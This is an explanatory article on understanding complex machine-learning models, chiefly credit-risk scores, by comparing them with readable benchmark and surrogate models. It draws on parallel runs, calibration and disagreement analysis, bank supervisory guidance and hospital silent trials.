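# Explaining a complex machine-learning model by running a simpler benchmark model beside it

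## What a simple model can show about a complex one

A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown. A bank's credit model, for example, uses facts such as an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay). An analyst chooses the model's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it until the model's estimates fit a record of past cases.

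Some machine-learning models are short enough for a person to read, but many modern ones have thousands or millions of terms, even though a computer can evaluate them in an instant. Analysts often study such a complex model by using a simple, readable one. They can run both on the same cases and see where their outputs differ, or they can fit the simple model to the complex model's outputs and study the fitted model. Engineers have used fitted models of this kind since the 1970s, and US bank supervisors were asking for comparisons between models by 2000.

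### Why some models can be read

Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results: y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on. Logistic regression, the traditional tool for estimating default, computes the same sum but treats it as the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the coefficient on missed payments is 0.7. One more missed payment then multiplies any applicant's odds of default by e^0.7, or about two, so a 5% chance of default becomes just under 10%. *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Ambati and Phan, 2017) describes the advantage of a linear model as having an output that moves in only one direction, at a defined rate, with the coefficient giving the size of the move. This also allows a lender using such a model to produce "reason codes", the automatic explanations sent with a refusal.

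A neural network has no such coefficient. It computes weighted sums of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats the process on the results through many layers. A tree ensemble is complicated for a different reason. One decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is debt above 40% of income? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number, and a small tree is easy to follow. An ensemble combines the numbers from hundreds of trees. An ensemble of 500 trees, each up to six questions deep, can have 32,000 end points, and a change in one input can alter the path through any of the trees.

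In both cases a formula exists and could be printed, but reading it would not help much, because no line in it gives the effect of debt. As debt grows, the output may rise, level off and fall again, and this pattern may differ between applicants. Lenders accept this for the sake of accuracy. According to Hall and colleagues, a lender that stays with linear models usually loses a couple of points of accuracy, which can be worth a lot of money on a large loan book.

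### The two-factor score

An invented lending score, small enough to check by hand, makes the difficulty concrete. It has two inputs: the applicant's debt, d, and income volatility, v, meaning how much the applicant's income swings from month to month. Each runs from −1 for the lowest value among applicants to +1 for the highest. Every value in that range is equally likely, and the two are independent, so knowing an applicant's debt gives no information about volatility. The score is

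f = d + 2dv

and a higher score means higher risk. Scores run from −3 to 3 and average 0. Anyone can read this formula, of course. It stands in for a complex model whose formula the analyst cannot read, so that the analyst can only submit values of d and v and record what comes back.

The term 2dv is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. Collecting the terms in d gives f = (1 + 2v)d, so the slope on debt (the change in score per unit of debt) is 1 + 2v.

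| Income volatility (v) | Slope on debt (1 + 2v) | Score at d = −0.5 | Score at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For applicants with volatile incomes, debt raises the score steeply. At v = −0.5, it has no effect. Below that, among the quarter of applicants with the most stable incomes, more debt lowers the score, so a heavily indebted applicant appears safer than an otherwise identical one with little debt. An analyst would want to find this reversal before the lender relied on the score.

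The obvious check, changing one input at a time, can miss an interaction between inputs. Suppose the analyst starts from the middle applicant, whose debt d and volatility v are both 0. The slope for debt is 1, and the slope for volatility is 2d, which is zero at that point. The analyst wrongly concludes that debt always adds risk and that volatility is irrelevant. The standard remedy is to vary several inputs together, which can reveal unexpected interactions. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), recommends this. It is easy with two inputs, but two hundred inputs have too many combinations to test, which is one reason to use a simple model as a guide.

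### Benchmark and surrogate

People often confuse two kinds of simple model because they can look identical on paper. Suppose a bank has a table of 10,000 past loans, and each row lists facts about the applicant, whether the applicant repaid, and the score the complex model gave. A simple regression trained to predict repayment from the applicant's facts is a *benchmark model*, while the same kind of regression trained to predict the score is a *surrogate*. Both have the same inputs and one coefficient per input.

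A benchmark is a readable model trained on the same loan history as the complex model, and comparing the two shows where the extra complexity changes the output. Giving both models the same cases over the same period is called a parallel run. The disagreement for a case is the complex model's output minus the benchmark's, on a common scale. A surrogate, by contrast, is a simple model trained to match the complex model's scores as closely as possible. Because its training data contain those scores but no repayments, its coefficients provide no evidence about whether the scores are any good. Hall and colleagues also warn that there are "few, possibly no, theoretical guarantees" that a surrogate represents the complex model well, so the analyst has to measure its fidelity, which is how closely the two sets of outputs match.

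*Distill-and-Compare* (2017), a paper on auditing models from the outside, uses both kinds of simple model on loan data. Its "mimic model", trained on a lender's risk scores, is a surrogate, and its "outcome model", trained on actual defaults, is a benchmark. Both have the same form and use the same cases and inputs. If the mimic model is faithful and the outcome model is accurate, a difference between them probably comes from a difference between the lender's scores and the actual defaults. A poor fit in either model would also produce differences, but those would not be evidence about the lender.

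Using a benchmark to explain the complex model's behaviour, or a surrogate to draw conclusions about borrowers, leads to mistakes. A large coefficient on debt in the benchmark is evidence about borrowers, but it does not show that the complex model uses debt, since that model may reach similar outputs through other inputs. The benchmark and the surrogate also miss different problems. If a clerical error in the loan history makes some group look safer than it was, the complex model and the benchmark may both reproduce the error, in which case their predictions for that group will barely differ. A surrogate could reveal the pattern, though somebody would still have to recognise it as an error. If the complex model gives too little weight to a factor that matters for repayment, a surrogate will only show a small coefficient for that factor, and the benchmark is needed to show that the factor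 matters.

So agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a close match with a benchmark as evidence in a model's favour but cautioned banks against taking too much comfort from it. They also said that a mismatch does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because the benchmark is only "an alternative prediction".

### What "debt drives the score" can mean

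Analysts, applicants and supervisors all want to know which factors drive an output, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Saying that debt matters to an applicant's score can mean three things. The first is *sensitivity*, meaning that the score changes when the debt entry changes and the other entries stay the same. The second is *contribution*, meaning that debt accounts for some of the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Hall and colleagues describe treeinterpreter, a software package that reports contributions for tree models by splitting a prediction into the overall average plus an amount for each input. The third is *causation in the world*, meaning that debt makes people default.

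Even in the two-factor score, sensitivity to a factor can differ from that factor's contribution. For an applicant with average debt (d = 0) and high volatility (v = 0.8), the slope on debt is 2.6, so the score is very sensitive to debt. But debt contributes nothing here, because the score is 0, exactly the average, and there is no gap to explain.

When d = 0.5 and v = −0.5, the score is again 0, and the slope on debt is zero, so no change in debt would move it. Whether debt contributed to this score depends on the order in which someone learns the two factors. The average score among all applicants with d = 0.5 is 0.5, so someone who learns the debt first would move the estimate from 0 to 0.5, then back to 0 after learning the volatility. Debt then contributed +0.5 and volatility −0.5. Someone who learns the volatility first finds an average of 0 among applicants with v = −0.5, and learning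 the debt changes nothing, so both contributions are zero. Both answers are correct. When factors interact, a contribution depends partly on the convention for dividing up the interaction, and anyone quoting a contribution should know which convention produced it.

Sensitivity and contribution are both facts about a formula, so they don't show what causes defaults. Suppose that, in the lender's records, people with very stable incomes and large debts did default less often, perhaps because earlier lenders had checked them carefully before lending so much. Large debt would then be a sign that a borrower had passed several checks, and the two-factor score would correctly predict low risk for that group. But it would still be a bad idea to tell a civil servant with no debts to borrow in order to become a safer customer, because borrowing would lower the score while very likely raising the real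 risk.

A surrogate cannot show how paying off a loan would affect a borrower's risk of default, because its training data contain no outcomes. The benchmark is trained on outcomes, but its coefficients describe which borrowers defaulted in the past, not what would happen if a given borrower paid off a loan. Both models may also have picked up coincidental patterns in the training data, a danger of machine learning that the German financial supervisor BaFin pointed out in *Machine learning in risk models* (2021). Evidence about causes has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment or a change in lending rules that altered some people's debts but not those of similar people.

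### Where the practice comes from

The surrogate is the older of the two ideas. It began in the 1970s, when engineers and operations researchers simulated queues, factories and inventories on slow computers, and each run took time and money. Robert Blanning proposed in 1974 that they build a "metamodel", a simple model of the simulation. Kleijnen (1975), in *A Comment on Blanning's "Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis"*, suggested using linear regression as the metamodel to measure how an output such as mean waiting time responds to an input such as the number of service stations. By the time Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) published *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, fitting a "cheaper predictor" to a computationally demanding program was a common objective. Their statistical approach attached an estimate of uncertainty to each prediction.

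An example in Barton's (2020) *Tutorial: Metamodeling for Simulation* shows both the appeal and the risk of using a simple model. He simulated a single queue in which one customer arrives per unit of time on average, with 5,000 customers per run, at six mean service times from 0.7 to 0.95. The straight line fitted to the average waits was −44.19 + 61.42x, where x is the mean service time. Its slope shows that slower service means longer waits, by roughly 0.6 time units for each extra 0.01 of service time. But at x = 0.7 the line predicts a wait of −1.2, which is impossible; the exact answer for this kind of queue is about 1.6. The line gets the direction of the effect right but the level wrong, even at a service time that was in the data. Barton recommends rescaling inputs to run from −1 to +1, as the two-factor score does, because a coefficient then describes a change within the range that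 the simulation covered.

Engineers still build some surrogates for speed rather than readability. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists neural networks and tree ensembles, which are hard to read, among the common surrogates for simulations. An engineer who wants speed can replace a slow simulation with a fast neural network, but a surrogate meant to explain a model has to be simple enough to read, and usually loses some fidelity as a result.

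Banks adopted benchmark models as a form of quality control. In May 2000 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, issued *Risk Modeling*, a bulletin on checking financial models. *Risk Modeling* listed comparison with other models as one of three general procedures, alongside independent review of a model's logic and comparison of its predictions with later events. For simple models, the OCC suggested building an identical copy independently and comparing the results. Where a copy would cost too much, a bank could compare the model with a second, well-validated "benchmark" model, ideally with identical inputs and theory, at least for a trial run. If the inputs and theory were identical, any difference in results would point to a mistake in the code. When they differed, as they usually did, the validator had to judge where the discrepancy came from.

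With machine learning, the analyst usually picks a benchmark of a different form on purpose, expects the outputs to differ, and studies the differences for what they show about the complex model. Bank supervisors' advice moved some way in this direction. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to investigate the sources and size of any discrepancy between a model and its benchmark. In a later letter, SR 15-18, quoted in slides from U.S. Bank, the Federal Reserve said firms should use "benchmark or challenger models" to assess their main models for all material portfolios.

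In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 document. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, accepts that examining a model's theory may suit some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. The guidance applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it covers credit scores built from neural networks or tree ensembles but not chatbots.

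## Setting up the parallel run

To run a readable model beside its complex one, a bank must first choose the readable model, and that choice limits what the run can show. The bank then decides whether to use old cases or new ones, makes sure both models get the same information, and converts their outputs to a common scale. A mistake in any of these steps produces disagreements between the models that are unrelated to how the complex model works.

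### Choosing the benchmark

The easiest benchmark to obtain is the model that the complex one would replace, because it already exists. Staff know where it tends to go wrong, and the comparison shows what would change if the bank switched. But the old model may use older loan data and fewer inputs, so a difference between the two models' results may come from its age rather than its simplicity.

A logistic regression built for the comparison, using the same loans and inputs as the complex model, avoids this problem. This takes more work, because someone has to decide by hand how to treat factors with nonlinear effects.

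*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a paper on a hospital warning system, uses both kinds of comparison. It compares the system with the rule-based scores a cardiac unit would otherwise use, to show what the hospital would gain by switching, and with simpler models trained on the same patients, to test whether the system's elaborate design matters. Logistic regression scored 0.758, a single tree ensemble 0.805 and the full system 0.816, so most of the improvement over logistic regression came with the single ensemble.

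A third option is a readable model that can bend. The best-known example is the *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the curves up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is the curve for one factor. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, g converts the probability to log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

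*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how the training works. The procedure first grows a small decision tree that uses only the first factor. It then grows a tree on the second factor alone to predict the remaining errors, and continues through the list. After the last factor, it returns to the first. Each tree changes the prediction only slightly, so the order of the factors hardly matters. Since no tree uses more than one factor, all the trees for a given factor, such as debt, add up to one curve that an analyst can plot.

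To score an applicant, the explainable boosting machine looks up one value on each curve and adds the values. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, explain that it can also find important pairs of factors and add a term for each pair. They tested it on five datasets, measuring how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In predicting which telecom customers would leave, it scored 0.851, against 0.804 for logistic regression and 0.85 for XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble. On card fraud, logistic regression scored slightly higher than the explainable boosting machine, 0.979 against 0.975. For credit scoring, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests from 2023 in which the explainable boosting machine performed about as well as XGBoost.

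An explainable boosting machine's fifty curves take longer to read than a logistic regression's fifty coefficients, and the boosting machine's flexibility lets it pick up the same coincidental patterns as the complex model. An analyst with enough time can run both benchmarks. Where the complex model disagrees with the logistic regression but not with the boosting machine, the disagreement probably comes from curved relationships or interactions between pairs of factors that the logistic regression could not represent.

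### Weak benchmarks and missing inputs

The two-factor score, f = d + 2dv, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the score is exactly right, so that loans to applicants with debt d and income volatility v eventually lose f on average, measured on the score's scale. The analyst fits several benchmarks to a large record of past loans, choosing for each the formula with the smallest average squared error.

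| Benchmark | Inputs | Fitted formula | Disagreement | Average squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for everybody | none | 0 | d + 2dv | 0.78 |
| Any curve in debt | d | d | 2dv | 0.44 |
| Linear regression | d and v | d | 2dv | 0.44 |
| Explainable boosting machine, single curves only | d and v | d | 2dv | 0.44 |
| Explainable boosting machine with a pair term | d and v | d + 2dv | 0 | 0 |

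With the first benchmark, the disagreement between the two models rises with debt. An analyst might credit the complex model with revealing the importance of debt, though a straight-line fit would have revealed it too. If the benchmark is weak enough, even the simplest patterns in the complex model's predictions look like insights.

The debt-only benchmark and the linear regression have the same formula, so both differ from the complex model by the same amount for any given applicant. The reasons differ, because the debt-only benchmark has no data on volatility, while the regression has that data but cannot represent an interaction. An analyst who ran only the debt-only benchmark could not tell whether the complex model gained from an extra column of data or from the way it combines the columns. Giving the benchmark every input rules out the extra data as the explanation. The 2011 US guidance,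 also published by the US deposit insurer, the FDIC (2024), accordingly told banks to use rigorous benchmark models and accurate, complete benchmark data.

A hospital's parallel run shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a machine-learning model for 90 days in the paediatric intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes, the model used 550 variables to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. Clinicians did not see its alerts. The run covered 1,005 patients and 99 emergencies. The model gave 1 to 24 hours' warning of 73% of the emergencies, while the hospital's rule-based tool caught 39% and staff caught 23% at their twice-daily meetings.

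Tweedy and colleagues also tried a version with only 12 variables. It caught 69%, and the four-point gap between it and the full model was not statistically significant, so most of the advantage over the rule-based tool did not depend on the other 538 variables. The small version still used tree ensembles, so we can't tell from this run whether a readable model would have done as well. The rule-based tool also raised fewer alerts, 0.12 per patient per day against 0.21, and any system will catch more emergencies if it raises more alerts. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* deals with this by setting each system's threshold so that all of them catch the same share of events, then comparing the number of alerts.

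### Old cases or new ones

In a historical replay, the analyst runs both models on archived cases. This takes days rather than months, the outcomes are already known, and the archive may include a recession. The danger is that the stored records contain information that arrived after the decision was made.

*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, a study at a British hospital trust, measured this effect. Data from patients' preassessment and booking forms were 85–95% complete in the historical records but only 45–55% complete when the researchers ran the model on new patients. A complex model that relied on those forms would look better in a replay than in live use, and some of its disagreement with a benchmark would come from data that neither model would have had in live use.

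The alternative is live running, in which both models score new cases as they arrive while the existing process makes every decision. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and other organisations call it shadow mode. Results are often worse than on archived cases. P-WIN caught 80% of emergencies in records from 2021 and 2022, but 73% in the live run. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* also reports a drop in a live run covering three months and 884 clinical notes, and attributes it to changes in how staff wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

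*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the trials reported standard accuracy measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was true in the clinic. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project now drafting guidance.

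A weakness of live running is that the existing process can change the outcomes used to judge the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials allocated rental assistance as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 received rental assistance, so the model and the existing process were choosing largely different people. If the assistance kept some of those 12 in their homes, correct predictions would count as mistakes. The researchers planned to run a randomised trial next.

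Lenders have a harder version of this problem because applicants they refuse never get the chance to repay or default. A live run can show how the two models differ on these applicants, but not which one was right. For a credit model, it makes sense to start with a replay, which exposes gross errors with little effort, and then run both models live to see how they handle the data that actually arrive.

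### Matching cases, inputs and times

Both models should read the same saved, timestamped copy of each case. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* describes a system at a Los Angeles hospital that fetched the list of surgical patients every 15 minutes but the model's clinical inputs only every six hours. If a benchmark there had used a faster feed than the complex model, the two could have scored the same patient using data from different times. Both models also need the same fallback for missing data. The P-WIN system in Philadelphia, for example, used the last stored values when a data request failed.

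Researchers should write down the rules for counting cases before anyone sees a result. Tweedy and colleagues recorded 363 emergencies but counted only 99, after excluding those in the first hour of an admission and those within 24 hours of an earlier emergency. These exclusions are reasonable, but someone who chose them after seeing the results could favour one model.

An outside auditor may not know all the inputs that a complex model uses. *Distill-and-Compare* tests for missing inputs by fitting a surrogate and a benchmark with the available inputs and checking whether their errors correlate. If the complex model uses an important input that the auditor lacks, the errors should correlate. For loans from the online lender Lending Club, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. For COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, it was between 0.10 and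 0.13, which suggests that the public data lack something COMPAS uses. Any disagreement between the surrogate and the benchmark on those data could then reflect the missing input.

### Putting both outputs on one scale

A complex model might give an applicant a score of 700 while the benchmark gives a 2% chance of default. Before subtracting one from the other, the analyst has to *calibrate* the score, which means converting it to the default rate among past applicants with similar scores. If 4% of past applicants with scores near 700 defaulted, a score of 700 becomes a 4% chance of default.

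The next step is usually to convert both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The complex model's 4% becomes −3.18 and the benchmark's 2% becomes −3.89. The difference is 0.71, so the complex model's odds of default are about twice the benchmark's.

Log-odds work well for studying factors because logistic regression and explainable boosting machines add up effects on that scale. A factor that doubles the odds raises one applicant's risk from 1% to about 2% and another's from 40% to 57%. In probabilities, the factor seems to matter far more for the second applicant, and an analyst could mistake this difference for an interaction. A lender estimating how much money is at stake will still want the probabilities.

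*Distill-and-Compare* found that calibration was necessary for two of the four scores it examined. One was a Chicago Police score, from 0 to 500, for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. Actual risk barely changed below a score of about 350 and then rose steeply. The paper corrects for this with a single curve that stretches or compresses the scale without changing anybody's rank. The analyst should fit one curve for the whole population. Calibrating each segment separately would pull both models towards the same average in every segment and could erase the disagreements the run is meant to find.

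### What to record, and for how long

For each case, the log needs to include the inputs as they stood at the time, the versions of both models, both outputs before and after calibration, the existing process's decision, and eventually the outcome. Some systems store more. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a silent run in Amsterdam that saves each patient's risk score every morning, along with the five factors that influenced it most. BaFin's 2021 principles, *Big data and artificial intelligence*, recommend keeping the full calibration and validation data for high-risk decisions and, for less risky ones, accept a record of how the firm selected and structured the data.

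The length of the run depends on how quickly cases and outcomes accumulate. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers six months and 1,052 admissions at a London children's hospital, with results broken down by month to show how much they varied. A hospital learns a patient's length of stay within days or weeks, but a lender that defines default over twelve months has to wait a year after the last loan in the run to know every outcome.

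A rough formula for the number of cases needed is n = (1.96s/m)², where s is the standard deviation of the quantity being estimated and m is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. In the two-factor example, the disagreement 2dv has a standard deviation of two-thirds, so about 170 cases are enough to estimate its average to within 0.1. Finding out which model is right takes more cases. The lender needs about 460 loans with known outcomes to measure a default rate of around 5% to within two percentage points.

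That number applies to each segment the lender wants to draw conclusions about, so if a segment has 2% of the borrowers, the whole sample would need about 23,000 loans. The COMPAS data in *Distill-and-Compare* cover fewer than 7,000 people, and only 0.5% of them are over 70. The surrogate and the benchmark differ for that group, but the difference is based on at most 35 people.

### When the models differ sharply

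Some disagreements between the models are large enough to need review before the run ends. BaFin describes a lender that already rates companies from their financial figures. A second process searches the companies' annual reports for informative keywords and produces a rating with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that each include some random variation. The lender normally combines the two ratings. If they differ significantly, a credit analyst compares the machine-learning result with an independent expert assessment and then decides. To do this, the analyst needs to know which keywords the model used and how they affected the rating.

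BaFin does not define "significant" numerically. The two ratings are also based on different information, so a discrepancy may only mean that the annual report contains news that the figures do not yet reflect.

The same principles suggest a graded response for automated decisions. Past a first threshold, a person must approve the result. Past a second, that person must first check the input data for oddities such as extreme values. Past a third, the process stops while the firm re-examines the model, which may need to be recalibrated or replaced.

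The choice of thresholds depends partly on how many cases the staff can review. In the two-factor score with a linear benchmark, a threshold of 1 in either direction would send about 15% of applicants to an analyst, all with both debt and volatility well away from the middle. A threshold of 1.4 would send about 5%. A random sample of cases on which the models agree is also worth reviewing, because both models can be wrong in the same way.

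*AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on lending to small businesses in Malaysia, proposes a rule that needs no analyst. A traditional scorecard and a newer model based on bank statements each rate the applicant, and the riskier rating stands. This can correct one model's underestimate of risk, but not an overestimate. If either model wrongly rates a sound business as risky, the business gets the bad rating.

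In a silent run, none of these rules changes the decision, because the existing process determines it. The analyst can still review the largest disagreements as they occur. If a review finds a mistake in a current decision, the bank should correct it and log the correction, because the correction may change the outcome.

### Machine learning as the challenger

Many banks reverse the roles, using the traditional model to make decisions and running a machine-learning model, called the *challenger*, beside it. When BaFin and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, consulted the industry in 2021, one respondent reported using machine learning only in this way, to accompany the development of traditional risk models. The supervisors found hardly any machine learning in the models that determine how much capital a firm must hold. According to the Federal Reserve letter quoted by U.S. Bank, a challenger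 is most useful if a bank develops and runs it independently of the main model. A challenger whose results feed into the bank's final estimates needs the same oversight as any other model.

A challenger can also be readable. In *Interpretable machine learning for default risk prediction in stress testing*, Zhao, Zhou and Wan (2026) built an explainable boosting machine to challenge a logistic regression on a real credit card portfolio. A stress test estimates how many borrowers would default in a severe downturn, so the timing of defaults matters. Their model uses *discrete-time survival analysis*, which divides each account's life into periods and estimates the chance of default in each period if the account has survived until then. For example, a steady 1% chance per month adds up to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, over a year.

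The challenger was about as accurate as the logistic regression, though it used a sample one-fifth the size and did not need the lengthy manual preparation of inputs. It also responded more strongly to economic conditions. Getting this response took extra work, because the curves in an explainable boosting machine come from trees and normally go flat beyond the range of the training data. If unemployment in the stress scenario were higher than any level in that data, an unmodified model would predict much the same outcome as it would for the highest level it was trained on.

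Other challengers are candidates to replace the current model. *AI-BAAM*'s system regularly retrains them on new data, and if one consistently beats the current model, bank officers review the results before putting it into use. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) reports that an XGBoost challenger identified many more defaults than a bank's existing model for car loans. It also examines the *swap set*, the applicants one model would accept and the other would refuse.

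A change of model would matter most for the swap set, but the bank can check only one of the two groups in it. It has repayment records for people it accepted and the challenger would have refused. To get records for people it refused and the challenger would have accepted, it would have to lend to some of them as an experiment.

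## Finding the factors behind the disagreement

The log of a parallel run shows how far the two models differ on each case, but not which factors are responsible. To find those factors, the analyst plots the disagreement, averages it over groups of cases and fits a readable model to it. Deciding which model is right is a separate task that requires real outcomes.

### Plots and averages

A histogram of the disagreement is the quickest check. If the average is well away from zero, one of the models is probably badly calibrated. A small cluster of cases far from the rest often comes from a data problem, such as a branch entering yearly income in the monthly income field.

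For the two-factor score, f = d + 2dv, the best linear benchmark was g = d, which left a disagreement of 2dv. The histogram of this disagreement peaks sharply at zero, and about 60% of applicants fall within 0.5 of zero, but the values range from −2 to 2. So the models differ a lot for some applicants, and the analyst has to find out who they are.

The natural next step is to sort applicants into bands by debt and average the disagreement in each band. Every average is zero, because applicants with volatile incomes cancel out those with stable ones. Sorting by volatility also gives zeros. The pattern appears only when the analyst sorts by both factors at once:

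| Average disagreement | Low volatility (v < 0) | High volatility (v > 0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (d > 0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Low debt (d < 0) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top right quadrant, debt and volatility each average 0.5, so 2dv averages 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. In the other quadrants, only the signs change. Cutting each factor into four bands shows more detail. The average is then 1.125 in the corner where both factors are highest and ±0.125 in the cells next to the centre.

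A two-way table only helps if the analyst knows which two factors to put in it, and 200 inputs make 19,900 pairs. Plotting individual cases can shorten the search. The disagreement in the two-factor score forms a bow tie when plotted against debt, because it is zero for everyone at d = 0 and ranges from −2 to 2 at d = 1. The average is flat, but the changing spread shows that debt interacts with another factor. The plot against volatility has the same shape, so the analyst would try pairing debt with volatility early.

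### Fitting a readable model to the disagreement

With many factors, it is easier to treat the disagreement as a quantity to predict. A linear regression of the disagreement, 2dv, on debt (d) and volatility (v) gives both factors a coefficient of zero and explains none of the variance. Replacing the straight lines with curves doesn't help, because the average disagreement is zero at every level of debt and at every level of volatility. Adding the product dv as a third input gives it a coefficient of 2, and the regression then explains all of the variance.

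A decision tree also does poorly. The usual training procedure is greedy. It picks the yes-or-no question that most reduces the error, then repeats this within each branch. But any split on debt or volatility alone leaves an average disagreement of zero on both sides, so no first question reduces the error. In a finite sample, random variation decides where the first split falls. Suppose it falls at d = 0.9. The next splits, on volatility at 0, give averages of ±0.95 for the 5% of applicants with d above 0.9 but only ±0.05 for the other 95%. This tree explains 11% of the variance in the disagreement, while the four quadrants explain 56%.

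*Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that greedy trees behave this way on XOR data, where a case is positive if exactly one of two factors is high. The first split is random, and the second splits the other factor at its midpoint. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) notes that a procedure that looks two splits ahead can find the quadrants directly.

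With only two inputs, a random first split at least uses a relevant factor. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, studied the case where most inputs are irrelevant and each has two possible values. For a pure product of two factors, a greedy tree cannot distinguish the relevant inputs from the rest, and the number of cases it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Random forests have the same weakness. Greedy trees generally do well if the terms of the formula can be ordered so that each adds at most one new factor.

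The full score d + 2dv meets this condition, because debt appears alone first and the second term adds only volatility. A tree fitted to the complex model's output would split on debt at 0 and then on volatility. Subtracting the benchmark removes the d term that would have led the tree to the interaction. The remaining disagreement, 2dv, does not meet the condition because it introduces both factors at once. It is therefore worth fitting one tree to the output and another to the disagreement, or giving the second tree some products of factors as extra inputs.

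Searching through many combinations also turns up coincidences. Fifty factors make 1,225 pairs, and if the analyst tests each pair at the usual 5% level, about 61 will look significant even if none matters. To guard against this, *Tempo* (2025), a tool for building predictive models, searches for unusual subgroups in one part of the data and measures them in another. An analyst can do the same with the disagreement by fitting the readable model to half the log and reporting how much variance it explains in the other half. If it explains only 10%, its coefficients, however plausible they look, describe a small part of the disagreement.

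### Which model is right

Suppose the analyst has confirmed that the complex model rates applicants with high debt and volatile incomes as riskier than the benchmark does. The analyst can then compare both models' predictions with actual losses to see whether the extra risk is real. In this quadrant of the two-factor example, the complex model predicts 1.0 on average and the benchmark predicts 0.5. If actual losses average about 1.0 on the same scale, the complex model is right. If they average 0.5, the benchmark is right, and if they average 0.2, both are wrong. The analyst also needs to check the other quadrants, because a real interaction should make heavily indebted applicants with stable incomes safer than the benchmark predicts.

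Chance can make this comparison inconclusive. If the complex model predicts that 4% of a segment will default and the benchmark predicts 2%, the predicted counts for 1,000 loans are 40 and 20. Chance alone typically moves these counts by about six and four, respectively. A result of 38 defaults would clearly favour the complex model, but 30 would not clearly favour either. With 100 loans, the predicted counts are four and two, and hardly any result would show which model is more accurate.

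The OCC (2011) told banks to determine whether gaps between forecasts and outcomes came from omitted factors, mistaken assumptions about interactions or linearity, or chance. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC still describes comparing outputs with real outcomes but no longer lists these causes.

To check whether a disagreement is due to chance, the analyst can retrain the complex model on several random halves of its training data. If its disagreement with the benchmark in some segment keeps changing sign, the model has probably fitted noise there. Leakage, in which replayed inputs contain later information, is harder to catch because archived outcomes will seem to confirm the complex model's predictions. For example, a loan record might include the date of the lender's last phone call. Collections staff mostly call people who have missed payments, so a complex model could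 use this field to predict defaults very well in old records but not in live use. An analyst who finds a surprisingly strong factor should check when staff fill in the field and repeat the outcome comparison on cases from a live run.

Data errors can mislead in a different way. Suppose the bank's software stores a missing income history as v = −1, the code for the most stable income. People with no income history may in fact be risky, and a complex model could learn that a volatility of exactly −1 indicates high risk, while a linear benchmark treats it as the safest value. The outcomes would support the complex model, but its rule would stop working once somebody fixed the software. Reading the original records for a few dozen of the largest disagreements is tedious but is the surest way to find such errors.

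### Comparing a score with outcomes, curve by curve

Sarah Tan and three colleagues developed the method in *Distill-and-Compare* for an outside auditor who has a company's scores and the later outcomes but cannot submit new cases to the model. The auditor trains a mimic model on the scores and an outcome model on the outcomes. Both are sums of curves, like an explainable boosting machine, so the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for a factor from the mimic model's. Where the result is positive, the company's model assigns more risk than the outcomes support. The auditor could not do this as simply with two decision trees or two neural networks.

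To separate real differences from noise, the method refits both models on many random subsets of the data and measures how much the curves move. If s is the height of the mimic model's curve at some value of a factor and o is the height of the outcome model's, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(s − o) ± 1.96 √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2Cov(s, o))

The covariance term is there because both models use the same cases. An unusual batch of people may push both curves up together, and this shared movement cancels out in the difference. Each interval applies to one point on one curve. An auditor who checks a hundred points should therefore expect a few to look significant by chance, although the intervals are designed to err on the wide side.

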